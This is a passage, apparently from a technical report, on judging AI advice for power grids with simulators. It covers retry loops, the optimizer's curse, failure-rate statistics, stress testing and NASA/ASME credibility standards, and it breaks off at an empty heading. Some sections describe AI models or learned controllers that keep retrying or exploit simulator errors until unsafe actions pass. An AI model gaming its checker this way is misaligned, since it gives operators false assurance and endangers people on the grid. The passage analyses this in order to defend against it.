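The DC calculations here ignore voltages. The limit of 80 is also artificial, since a computer can run 1,035 of these calculations quickly. But a grid with 5,000 lines and transformers has about 12.5 million pairs of them, so someone has to choose which pairs to simulate. The N-1 rule needs only one simulation per component, so there is rarely a good reason to let the AI model choose which single outages to test.

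### The user effect in nuclear safety

People make these set-up mistakes too, so different teams can get different answers from the same simulator on the same problem. Nuclear engineers call this difference the "user effect". *User Effects on the Thermal-Hydraulic Transient System Code Calculations* (Aksan et al., 1993) examined it in the programs that engineers use to analyse reactor safety and license plants. These programs calculate how water and steam move through a reactor's cooling system.

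Much of the difference comes from choices that the problem statement leaves open. The user has to divide the pipes and vessels into cells, for instance, and a coarse division can blur a temperature difference that drives the flow. *Interaction of User and Models on System Code Predictions* describes an exercise in which six European groups simulated the same natural-circulation cooling test and looked at how their choices of cells affected the results. The groups used five different programs, so the exercise couldn't cleanly separate the user's effect from the program's.

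Calculating the uncertainty doesn't remove the user effect. Baccou, Zhang and colleagues (2019) report in *Development of good practice guidance* that some methods for estimating the uncertainty in a simulator's inputs also had a strong user effect, so two teams could disagree about the error bars as well as the answer. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has published a report on reducing the effect, *Good Practices for User Effect Reduction* (Ashley, El-Shanawany and colleagues, 1998).

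Rewording a request to an AI model can have a similar effect to changing the person who uses the simulator. Success with the full method was 6.8 percentage points lower on average on 80 PowerCodeBench problems that people had described in their own words than on the main set. Language models also did worse when a request described a component by a rule, such as "the most heavily loaded line", than when it gave the component's number.

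An AI model could make the user effect harder to notice. Nuclear engineers discovered it because several teams worked on the same problem and got different results. If twenty grid operators use the same AI model, it may make the same questionable choice for all of them, and the consistent results would look reassuring. Having an engineer set up a sample of the cases separately would restore some of the disagreement that makes the effect visible.

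### Trying until something passes

Now suppose the set-up is perfect but the simulator has some error, as every simulator does. An AI model proposes an action and, if the simulator rejects it, proposes another. Every action it can propose would actually put a line 5 MW over its limit. The simulator's error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 MW.

An action passes only if the simulator underestimates the load by at least 5 MW, so every pass is wrong. Because 5 MW is half a standard deviation, the chance of this is 31%. If the errors on different actions are independent, the chance that at least one of n actions passes is 1 − 0.69ⁿ, which is 77% for four attempts (the limit in OperAItor) and 99.9% for twenty.

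The errors on similar actions usually have something in common, such as the same wrong line rating, and this reduces the effect of retrying:

| Attempts | Independent errors | Half the error variance shared | Same error every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 4 | 77% | 60% | 31% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 85% | 31% |

Retrying doesn't always make a pass less trustworthy. If each new proposal is as likely to be safe as the first, regardless of earlier results, the false clearance rate stays the same however many attempts the AI model gets. Retrying becomes a problem when the AI model has no safe action to offer. With one attempt, the simulator would usually reject the advice and someone would investigate, but with twenty, the AI model is likely to find an unsafe action that passes.

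In 950 of 1,000 hypothetical situations, every action the AI model proposes is safe, and in the other 50 every action is unsafe. As in the earlier example, the simulator passes 98% of safe actions and 5% of unsafe ones, and its errors are independent.

| Attempts allowed | Safe actions passed | Unsafe actions passed | False clearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 931 | 2.5 | 0.27% |
| 4 | 950 | 9.3 | 0.97% |
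| 20 | 950 | 32 | 3.3% |

A pass is also much weaker evidence of safety if it follows failed attempts. In this example, an action that passes on the first attempt has a 0.27% chance of being unsafe. That rises to 11% for a pass on the second attempt and 86% on the third, because few safe actions fail twice. Real situations are less clear-cut, but a report that records only "passed", without the number of attempts, leaves out important evidence.

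Choosing the best of many simulated results causes a related problem, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the option that looks best is on average too favourable, because errors in an option's favour help it look best. If the AI model simulates twenty of the actions above and picks the one with the lowest load, the simulator will on average show that action 13.7 MW below the limit when it is really 5 MW above. A comfortable margin is therefore less reassuring when it was selected as the best of twenty.

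Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. If s is the simulated load relative to the limit, μ the average true value for actions of this kind, τ the standard deviation of those true values and σ the standard deviation of the simulator's error, the corrected estimate is

μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (s − μ)

With μ = 5, τ = 5 and σ = 10, the fraction is 25/125, or 0.2. The simulated −13.7 MW becomes 5 − 0.2 × 18.7, or about 1.3 MW over the limit, and the action fails. This calculation is difficult because someone has to know how good the AI model's proposals usually are and how large the simulator's errors are.

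A search can also leave no margin even when it makes few attempts. Shamseldein's agent finds how much power a node can take by repeatedly halving a range, running a full study each time, until the range is no wider than 1 MW. It returns the largest value that passes. If the simulator is as likely to overstate the true limit as to understate it, that value will be too high about half the time. This may be acceptable for an early planning estimate, but an operator would need to subtract a margin.

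A controller that learns by trial and error may run millions of simulations, far more than a retry loop, and training reinforces whatever scores well. People who evolve virtual creatures or train simulated robots have often found that the highest-scoring designs depended on flaws in the simulated physics. Some creatures moved by pushing parts of their bodies into each other, so that the contact calculation threw them forward. The search does not distinguish a clever way of moving from one that exploits a bug. A grid controller could similarly learn to favour switching actions whose overloads the simulator underestimates. Such learning is one source of the shared errors described earlier.

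Developers can make the same mistake with their own tests. When She and colleagues extended their test to 164 conversations, PFAgent completed only 61% of them, although its average score was 99.14 out of 100. Nearly all the failures were code that was right in substance but not in the form the grading program required. They used the failures to write new rules for the language model, and PFAgent then completed all of the same 164 conversations. The improvement is real for those conversations, but it is little evidence of how PFAgent would do on new ones. Shamseldein used separate sets of conversations to improve the agent and to report results, and confirmed that no user message appeared in both.

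### When retries help

Despite these problems, retry loops correct many real mistakes. In PowerCodeBench, ten open models given selected documentation had an average success rate of 36.7% on the first attempt. Up to three rounds of repair using only error messages raised this to 45.3%. *Enhancing LLMs for Power System Simulations* (2024) describes an earlier agent that combined retrieval with error feedback. It succeeded in 93% and 97% of tasks with two simulation tools, while language models working alone succeeded in under 30% of the complex tasks.

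In these cases the AI model tried again because the program had crashed or contained an error, not because the simulator had rejected an action. Fixing a misspelled function name doesn't favour actions that the simulator gets wrong. But a repair can still change what the program calculates. Wu and colleagues found that many repaired programs ran without returning the requested quantity. PFAgent's repair loop stops as soon as the code runs without an error. Under Meng and colleagues' recommendations, an AI model may try to fix a syntax error by itself, but a solver that fails to converge needs a diagnosis, and a change to an assumption needs approval.

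Retrying after a rejection can also help if the AI model uses the reason for the rejection. Suppose the simulator reports an overload and the AI model's next proposal lowers the load by 15 MW. If the first proposal was really 5 MW over the limit, the new one is 10 MW under it, and the simulator passes it 84% of the time. Twenty small variations that each leave the line 5 MW over the limit are much more suspicious. A useful rule would require each new proposal to change the load by more than the simulator's typical error.

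### Keeping the AI model away from the final check

The simplest protection is to let the AI model propose the action but not the test. Fixed software can load the current network, apply the action, run a list of failures that engineers have chosen and read the results. The AI model could add failures to the list but not remove any. Kemabonta and colleagues wrote down their pass criteria before simulating any fault and recorded a digital fingerprint of the file, which would reveal any later change. They later applied a different rule for generators falling out of step, because an earlier stopping rule had wrongly ended some runs. The fingerprint couldn't prevent that, but anyone can compare the rule they used with the one they wrote down.

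If the AI model does set up the run, software should save the exact inputs, solver settings, warnings and failed attempts. Meng and colleagues point out that reporting only the successful runs makes an agent look more reliable than it is. The saved inputs are most useful if they are compared with the real grid before the action is taken. For the three lines, a program could simulate the present state and compare the result with the meters, which show 100 MW on each line. The night-time case would give 50 MW, the wrong units 0.1 MW, and the extra line 75 MW, so this comparison would catch three of the five mistakes in the first table. The fixed list of failures would catch the missing outage, and fixed code for reading the results would prevent the last mistake.

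Engineers can also hold back a second simulator that the AI model can't use during its search. Take the case in which every action is really 5 MW over the limit, and suppose the second simulator's errors are the same size as the first's but independent of them. The table gives the chance that an unsafe action is accepted, with and without a rule that the second simulator must show a margin of at least 15 MW.

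| Attempts on the first simulator | First simulator only | Plus a held-back simulator | Held-back simulator with a 15 MW margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 10% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 77% | 24% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 31% | 2.3% |

However, the margin would also reject about two-thirds of actions that are really 10 MW below the limit. The protection holds only if the AI model gets a single attempt at the second simulator. If the model can revise its advice after a rejection and try again, it is searching for advice that passes both simulators, so a rejection at this stage should go to an engineer.

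## What can simulation show about rare failures?

A dangerous failure may be too rare to appear in simulation, even when fixed software sets up every run correctly. Suppose engineers simulate 10,000 situations, drawn at random in the proportions they expect on the real grid. In each one, the simulator applies the AI model's advice and plays out the next few hours, and the grid stays within every limit. The advice could still fail in one of every 20,000 situations on average. At that rate, 10,000 runs would show no failure about 61% of the time.

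### The rule of three

If every run has the same chance p of failing, and the runs are independent, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound on p, statisticians ask how high it could be before a clean record became surprising, which by convention means a chance of 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which gives the rule of three, p ≈ 3/n. After 10,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.03%. Lowering that bound to 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean runs.

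The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 uses the same calculation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that a vehicle must drive a distance of −ln(α) / A without a hazardous event, where A is the highest acceptable rate of such events and α is the accepted chance of passing a vehicle whose true rate is A or higher. If α is 5%, the distance is about 3 / A.

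The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would turn up less than 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that the true rate is below the bound, which also depends on how likely different rates were beforehand, as in the earlier Bayes example.

A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a claim of one in 10,000 needs about 47,000 runs. Developers may prefer to fix the AI model and restart the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite an earlier result that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the fix changed nothing. In their example, a claim that needs 4,602 runs without a failure needs 9,229 runs in total if one fails.

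The runs also have to be independent. Thirty thousand slight variations on one hot afternoon test little beyond that afternoon's conditions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) includes doubt about independence in the calculation, and Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence can change the result significantly.

### Rates too low to test

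Some safety requirements are far stricter than one in 10,000. For civil aircraft, the usual limit is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000.

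Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from the improvement they see as they remove bugs. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayes' rule. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure and only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. A 50% chance of running another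 billion would require a billion failure-free hours first. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours can claim a median time to failure of a million hours only if they more or less believed that figure before testing.

The arithmetic still holds, but computers are much faster now. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If each test took a tenth of a second, a system with one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing instead of a million years. They thought such systems were unusual, but grid advice fits the description fairly well, since an AI model may advise only a few times an hour. Three billion simulated actions, enough to bound the failure probability at one in a billion per action, would take 1,000 processors three and a half days at a tenth of a second each. If the AI model took five seconds to answer, they would take about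 six months.

Revisiting their argument after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that very long simulated tests had become feasible. The remaining limit, they wrote, is whether anyone can trust the test equipment and the means of judging the results. They also rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that no one can ever demonstrate a failure probability below about one in 10,000 or 100,000; what engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence.

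### Using what engineers already know

Another answer to the 1993 papers is to use other evidence, such as proofs about part of the software or the record of similar systems. Bayes' rule can combine this evidence with test results, but it needs a prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Engineers can rarely justify a prior in that much detail, and the details they invent may determine the result when the tests show no failures.

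Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. An engineer might state only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some design goal ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result. For a claim that the rate is below p, the worst prior puts all the confidence exactly at ε and all the doubt just above p, where a clean record is least likely to expose it. After n clean runs, the confidence in the claim is then at least

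θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the claim of one in 10,000, with a design goal of one in a million, 95% confidence takes this many clean runs:

| Confidence in the design goal before testing | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 51,900 |
| 50% | about 29,700 |
| 90% | about 7,500 |

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. Under the rule of three, a car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. If engineers are already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, it needs only 69 million miles, but if they are 10% confident, it needs 476 million.

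Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% prior belief could rest on a simple safety system, separate from the AI model, that engineers can verify by conventional means. That seems reasonable for a system that stops a car, and relays play a similar role in a power grid. The 90% is much harder to justify for the AI model alone. With only this prior belief, no amount of failure-free testing supports a claim stricter than the design goal. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that claims of extreme reliability still depend heavily on the prior belief.

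The method can also show when a convenient prior is too optimistic. The figure of 4,602 clean runs above was calculated with a uniform prior, under which all failure rates are equally likely. When Salako and Muhammad kept only three broad beliefs from that prior and assumed the worst about everything else, the same claim required between 39,000 and 47,000 clean runs.

Updating an AI model weakens its test record. In the driving example, suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles. The new version needs about 19 million failure-free miles of its own if engineers are 99% confident that it is at least as safe as the old one, and about 170 million if they are only 80% confident.

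Another problem is recording failures without their type. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that allows or blocks a car's next move. It can fail by blocking a safe move or by allowing a dangerous one. If the log records only that the monitor failed, even a deliberately cautious calculation can be dangerously optimistic. A log of a simulator's errors should likewise separate false clearances from needless rejections.

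### A bound on the simulated failure rate

All these calculations assume that the test conditions resemble real use. Failure-free tests in a simulator bound the failure rate there, but the real rate can be much higher.

Take the 30,000 clean runs that bound the simulated rate at 0.01%. In the real grid, 0.5% of operating hours have an unmodelled condition, such as a relay whose real setting differs from the one on file, and 10% of the actions taken in those hours fail. That adds 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, five times the bound. If the simulator is accurate the rest of the time, more runs make little difference:

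| Clean simulated runs | Bound on the simulated rate | Added by unmodelled conditions | Bound on the real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.051% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.05% | 0.0501% |

An operator who carries out 20 actions a day would have a failure from the unmodelled conditions about every 100 days. Someone who relied on the 0.01% figure would expect at least 500 days between failures.

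For driving, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, likewise separate the gap between simulated and measured failure rates into chance, which shrinks with more tests, and the simulator's bias, which remains until someone improves the simulator. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose that a claim about a deployed system should be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. In the table, the weakest piece is the evidence about unmodelled conditions.

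### Making rare conditions common

Random runs spend most of their time on uneventful hours. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more frequent in the simulation and then corrects the result. If p(x) is the real probability of a set of conditions x, and q(x) is the probability used in the simulation, the estimated failure rate after n runs is

(1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't. Each failure counts for less if the simulation made its conditions more likely than they really are.

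For example, an action might cause an overload only if a nearby line trips soon afterwards and a particular relay also malfunctions. If the chance of the trip is one in 1,000 and the independent chance of the malfunction is one in 100, the true failure rate is one in 100,000. Engineers simulate the action 1,000 times but give each event a chance of one in two. About 250 runs fail, and each failure has a weight of (0.001 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.00004. The estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.00004 / 1,000, or one in 100,000, with a typical error of about 5%. Ordinary random sampling would need about 33 million runs to be as precise.

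The estimate is only as accurate as the assumed probabilities and the simulator's physics. If the relay really malfunctions one time in 20, the true failure rate is five times higher, but the simulation still produces about 250 failures and the same estimate. If the simulated grid survives a combination that would bring down the real one, the simulation won't count those runs as failures.

Importance sampling can also miss failures if it concentrates on the wrong conditions. Suppose the engineers focus on hot afternoons, but the grid has a second weakness on cold mornings that causes one failure in 10,000 actions. If the altered probabilities produce a cold-morning failure in only one run in 100,000, there is a 99% chance that 1,000 runs will miss it. If they do, the estimated failure rate will be about eleven times too low, and its calculated error will still look small.

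Developers often test a set of chosen dangerous scenarios without weighting the results by how often each scenario occurs in service. This can find faults quickly, but without the weighting, the share of tests that fail isn't the failure rate in service. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues show that chosen scenarios don't always find faults faster than random operation. If a fault appears in only one scenario out of 100, and that scenario makes up half of real operation, only 1% of tests spread evenly over the scenarios will cover it, compared with about half of tests drawn at random from real operation.

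### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing tries to find the most likely sequence of events that leads to failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out why likelihood matters. An oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, so a search that ignores likelihood will find a crash, but that crash may be too unlikely to be worth designing against.

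The method uses a learning algorithm to search for disturbances that make the system fail. At each time step, the algorithm chooses disturbances such as sensor noise or another aircraft's turn. It scores each sequence by adding up the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities. If the sequence ends without a failure, the algorithm subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance from failure, measured for example by the gap between two aircraft. The penalty steers the search towards failures, and including the probabilities makes it favour likely ones.

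In a grid, a line trip followed by a relay malfunction might have a probability of one in 100,000, for a score of −11.5. Three unrelated line trips might have a probability of one in a billion, for a score of −20.7. If both sequences black out the city, the search ranks the first higher.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. They looked for the most likely ways two or three aircraft could nearly collide despite the system, and reported them to the developers. They also searched for cases in which ACAS X failed but the older system, TCAS, didn't. Grid engineers could likewise look for conditions in which the grid fails after the AI model's action but would have survived without it. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changed the scoring to favour severe errors as well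 as likely ones.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a commercial planner, the software that chooses a car's path. More than 2,000 random simulations produced no failures. Adaptive stress testing and DiFS, a method that trains a generative neural network to produce failing cases, each found some within 300 simulations. These results are compatible because, by the rule of three, 2,000 runs without a failure show only that the simulated failure rate is probably below 0.15%, and the failures that the searches found may be much rarer than that.

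This kind of search doesn't give a failure rate. The most likely path to failure may have a probability of one in a million while 10,000 less likely paths add up to one in 1,000. An unsuccessful search also doesn't prove that there are no failures. The ranking again depends on the assumed probabilities. If engineers enter the relay malfunction as one in 10 million instead of one in 100, the search will rank the three line trips above it. Because the search runs inside the simulator, it can return a failure that real equipment would never suffer, or miss one that depends on physics the simulator omits. Engineers can check a reported failure against the equipment, but they have nothing to check when the search misses one.

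### Failures that an N-1 list leaves out

Grid operators usually work through the N-1 list of single-component losses instead of sampling failures at random. The list doesn't give the probability of each loss or cover losses that happen together.

Checking every pair of failures is also manageable, at least with simple calculations. If each check takes a thousandth of a second, one processor could cover the 12.5 million pairs in a grid of 5,000 lines and transformers in three and a half hours. The same grid has about 21 billion triples, which would take eight months. If each check is instead a dynamic simulation that takes a minute, the pairs alone would take 24 years. Engineers therefore have to choose which combinations to simulate, and the tests by Mylonas and colleagues showed how hard that is even on a small network.

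Probabilities could guide the selection, but multiplying the rates of single failures often gives badly wrong estimates because one failure can cause another. A storm can also bring down several lines within minutes, and relays can have hidden faults, which have no effect until some other disturbance exposes them.

In a hypothetical grid of 1,000 lines, each line has four neighbours and trips once a year, and operators need half an hour after each trip to make the grid secure again. If trips are independent, two neighbouring lines will trip within the same half-hour about once in four years. But if each neighbour's relay has a one in 1,000 chance of a hidden fault that makes it disconnect a healthy line when the line next to it trips, there will be four more double losses a year. Assuming independence therefore understates their frequency by a factor of about 18. An importance sampling study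 that used the independent rates would make the same error.

A hidden fault can also cause a blackout after an action passes the N-1 check. In the three-line example, all three lines are in service and together carry 240 MW to the city. Each is rated at 160 MW. One relay should disconnect its line at 200 MW, but someone has set it to 140 MW by mistake. An AI model recommends raising the total to 300 MW. The action passes the N-1 check because, if one line is lost, the other two would carry 150 MW each. In the real grid, if one of the lines with a correctly set relay is lost, the faulty relay disconnects a second line. The third then has to carry all 300 MW, and its own relay disconnects it too.

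Before the change, losing one line would have left 120 MW on each of the others, too little to trigger the faulty relay. The grid could have run for years and survived many line trips without revealing the fault. If an AI model moves power closer to the limits, old failure statistics can therefore understate the risk, even if every action passes the N-1 check.

A simulation that traces how each relay trip leads to the next, as was needed for the Iberian collapse, would reproduce this blackout only if it used 140 MW for the relay, but the file lists 200 MW. Engineers can work around this by assuming that each relay in turn is faulty. This adds one set of simulations per relay, but they don't need to know which relay is actually faulty.

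## How is a simulator judged fit for a particular decision?

More simulated runs can't correct a simulator that is wrong about the case at hand, so someone has to judge beforehand whether it is good enough. Rykiel's definition of validation implies that they have to judge it separately for each use.

Two standards describe how to make this judgment. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40 in 2018 for simulators of medical devices. It belongs to a family of standards for fields ranging from solid mechanics to manufacturing (ASME, 2026). NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) covers simulators that support critical decisions about spacecraft and their ground equipment. The steps in these standards also apply to simulators that check AI advice on power grids, though neither standard addresses that use.

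### Rating the risk of relying on the simulator

*In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) explains that an assessment under V&V 40 starts with the question of interest, which is the decision someone has to make. The engineers then write down the context of use, which is what the simulator will contribute to the decision and what other evidence there will be.

In the three-line example, suppose the AI model advises opening one line tonight, when the city will use only 150 MW. The question is whether the grid will stay within its limits even if it then loses another line. The simulator computes that the last line would carry 150 MW, which is below its rating on file of 160 MW, so the advice passes. The other evidence is meter readings from ordinary days, when all three lines are in service and none carries more than 100 MW.

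The next step is to rate the risk of relying on the simulator. Both standards combine the simulator's influence, meaning how much of the decision rests on it, with the consequence of a wrong decision. NASA suggests five grades of each:

| Simulator's influence | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Low | Medium | High | High | High |
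| Significant | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Moderate | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Minor | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Negligible | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

A use rated "high" is a clear candidate for all 43 of NASA's requirements. For a use rated "medium", project managers and a technical authority decide how much of the standard to apply.

If the last line overloads and trips, the city loses power, which the engineers might rate as a significant consequence. Nobody has measured this grid with only one line in service. If the engineers have ample records from similar lines elsewhere, the simulator's influence is also significant and the use is rated "high". Limited measurements of the real lines would reduce the influence to moderate and the rating to "medium".

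If there are no measurements, not even from similar lines, the influence is controlling. Credible results from a second simulator would lower it to significant. But an AI model's agreement with the first simulator shouldn't lower the rating if the model was trained on that simulator's output, as many are. NASA (2026) points out in its handbook for the standard that such a copy takes on all the assumptions and limitations of the original and adds its own.

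The same simulator can carry different risks in different uses. In *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, the consequence of error was medium in both uses, but the simulator's influence was high in one and medium in the other. The engineers did all the testing to the stricter standard and set the pass mark for each comparison according to the risk of the relevant use.

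### Setting the evidence and making the comparison

V&V 40 doesn't give step-by-step instructions for testing. As *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* explains, it helps engineers decide how rigorous the tests have to be, given the risk. NASA grades the evidence for validation on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | All outputs match measurements of the real system in its real environment, over its full range of operation |
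| 3 | All important outputs match the real system in a representative environment, over much of that range |
| 2 | At least some important outputs match measurements of a similar system |
| 1 | Engineers have checked that the equations and assumptions suit the problem |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence |

NASA requires each project to set its own thresholds and report any shortfall, rather than prescribing a level for each decision. The handbook advises fixing the criteria before the tests begin, so that the results don't influence what counts as acceptable.

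The engineers first verify the simulator, for instance on a problem with a known solution. They then compare its output with the measurements, taking account of the uncertainty in both. For a match, NASA requires the two uncertainty ranges to overlap at least partly, which is a weak test by itself. A simulated load of 150 MW, plus or minus 30 MW, overlaps with almost any plausible reading, but the load could then be as high as 180 MW, well over the rating. Viceconti and colleagues similarly call a simulator suspect if it agrees with experiments but its underlying assumptions are very uncertain.

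The comparison also has to involve the quantity that matters. The simulated flows on the three lines could match the meters every day for years without revealing that the true rating is 144 MW, because the rating is an input that the simulator doesn't compute. Temperature and sag limit how much a line can carry, and the meters measure neither. Under "applicability", V&V 40 requires engineers to consider how far the tested conditions are from the intended ones, and how far the measured quantities are from the one they need to know.

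NASA grades the source of the input data separately from validation. Validation of the simulated flows might earn a 4, while the rating earns a 0 because it was copied from an old file that nobody can trace. NASA warns against combining the grades. If verification also earned a 4, the average would be 2.7, which would hide the risk that a wrong rating could make the pass worthless.

The last step is to report the gaps to the decision-maker. NASA requires an estimate of the uncertainty, or a clear statement that no estimate exists. The report must also list unmet criteria, violated assumptions, software warnings and known defects. For the three lines, the most useful entry would probably be that nobody knows where the 160 MW came from.

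An operator has no time to repeat this assessment for each piece of advice. NASA's standard separates a simulator's permissible uses, which its developers define once, from each proposed use. Grid engineers could similarly assess a simulator for a class of actions, such as opening one line when demand is below 150 MW. Fixed software could then check whether each new piece of advice belongs to the class.

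### The validation domain

A simulator's validation domain is the range of conditions in which engineers have compared it with measurements. NASA defines it more narrowly, as the range in which the simulator agreed well with the measurements, and allows each output to have its own domain.

A simulator can be crude and still cover the whole domain it needs. The one that predicts solar power on the International Space Station uses a simplified shape for the station and includes little reflected light. Engineers compared its predictions with video and with measurements from the solar arrays in orbit, and the handbook gives it as an example of level 4.

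Checking each input separately can miss a case that is outside the domain. Suppose engineers have tested a grid simulator with three lines carrying a total of 300 MW, and with two lines carrying a total of 180 MW. An AI model then advises carrying 300 MW on two lines. The simulator has a good record with two lines and a good record at 300 MW, but nobody has tested that combination.

NASA allows a simulator to be used outside its domain, but the results must then carry a warning that identifies the limit, how far the use exceeds it, and how that might affect the results. For tonight's switching, the warning could be that the measurements stop at 100 MW on a line and the simulated case reaches 150 MW. The total flow isn't in much doubt, because the last line has to carry whatever the city uses. The voltage at the city is less certain, because the voltage drop along a line grows with the current.

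### Crater and the loss of *Columbia*

NASA developed its standard partly in response to the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. During the launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the possible damage with Crater, a formula fitted to tests in which small projectiles hit the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported later that year that the foam had up to 640 times the volume of the debris used to calibrate Crater.

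Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium structure to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had predicted deeper holes than occurred in the tests with small projectiles, and because it didn't account for the denser layer at the bottom of each tile. Both points were correct, but no test had shown whether Crater still overestimated the damage from something hundreds of times larger. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. On 1 February the shuttle broke up during re-entry and all seven people on board died.

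Outside the validation domain, the engineers had no good evidence for Crater's answer or for the usual correction to it, so they needed other evidence, such as the images. The fatal hole was in a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing, not in the tiles, so the accident does not show that they should have believed Crater. A grid operator would make a mistake similar to the engineers' by dismissing a predicted overload because "the simulator always exaggerates", if all the earlier exaggerations came from much smaller switching actions.

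### How engineers validate a grid simulator

The FDA, the US medical regulator, notes that V&V 40 implicitly assumes validation against planned, well-controlled bench tests. A whole power grid can't be tested this way, so engineers test individual generators and use recordings of real disturbances for the rest.

In a staged test, engineers make a small change at one generator, such as a step in its voltage target, and record the response. They then adjust the generator's settings in the simulator until the simulated response matches. These tests are well controlled, but owners keep the changes small to avoid damaging the machine or disturbing the grid. The tests therefore provide little information about the limiters and relays that act only in a severe event.

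Replay tests a simulated plant against recordings of real disturbances. The recordings come from synchrophasors, instruments that measure voltage and current many times a second with precise time stamps. Engineers feed the voltage and frequency recorded at the plant's connection into the simulation, then compare the simulated power output with the recorded output. Since the recording stands in for the rest of the grid, a mismatch suggests an error in the simulated plant or in the measurements. But a good match in a mild disturbance doesn't show that the plant would stay connected in a worse one.

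The 1996 blackout prompted western utilities to make this kind of testing routine, and national rules followed. NERC's standards require owners of larger generators to check the simulator's representation of their voltage controls and governors against a test or a recording, generally every ten years. A separate standard requires planners to compare simulations of the grid with its actual behaviour at least every two years, including its response to a disturbance if a suitable one has occurred. The planners write their own guidelines for what difference is unacceptable, so complying with the standard doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy.

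The Texas events showed that solar, wind and battery plants need more attention. In October 2023 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC, which it oversees, to write new standards for these plants in stages up to November 2026. The order covers data sharing, validation of plant models, planning studies and the plants' performance during disturbances.

Testing a whole grid can reveal errors in its simulator. In a 2001 study, engineers at what is now the Western Electricity Coordinating Council deliberately tripped large generators, with automatic generation control switched off, and recorded the grid's frequency. The simulated frequency fell much less than the real one, because only about 40% of the simulated governor response occurred on the real grid. Many steam plants were running at a fixed output or had other controls that cancelled the governor's action. Kosterev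 and colleagues had found much the same error in their study of the 1996 blackout.

WECC's engineers then changed how the simulator represented these plants. The revised simulator matched the recorded frequency in the tests and in other large disturbances, which is better evidence than matching the tests alone. These matches support using it to predict frequency after the loss of a generator. They provide much less support for using it to predict a voltage collapse like the Iberian one, because that depends on different equipment.

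### Simulators that learn from data

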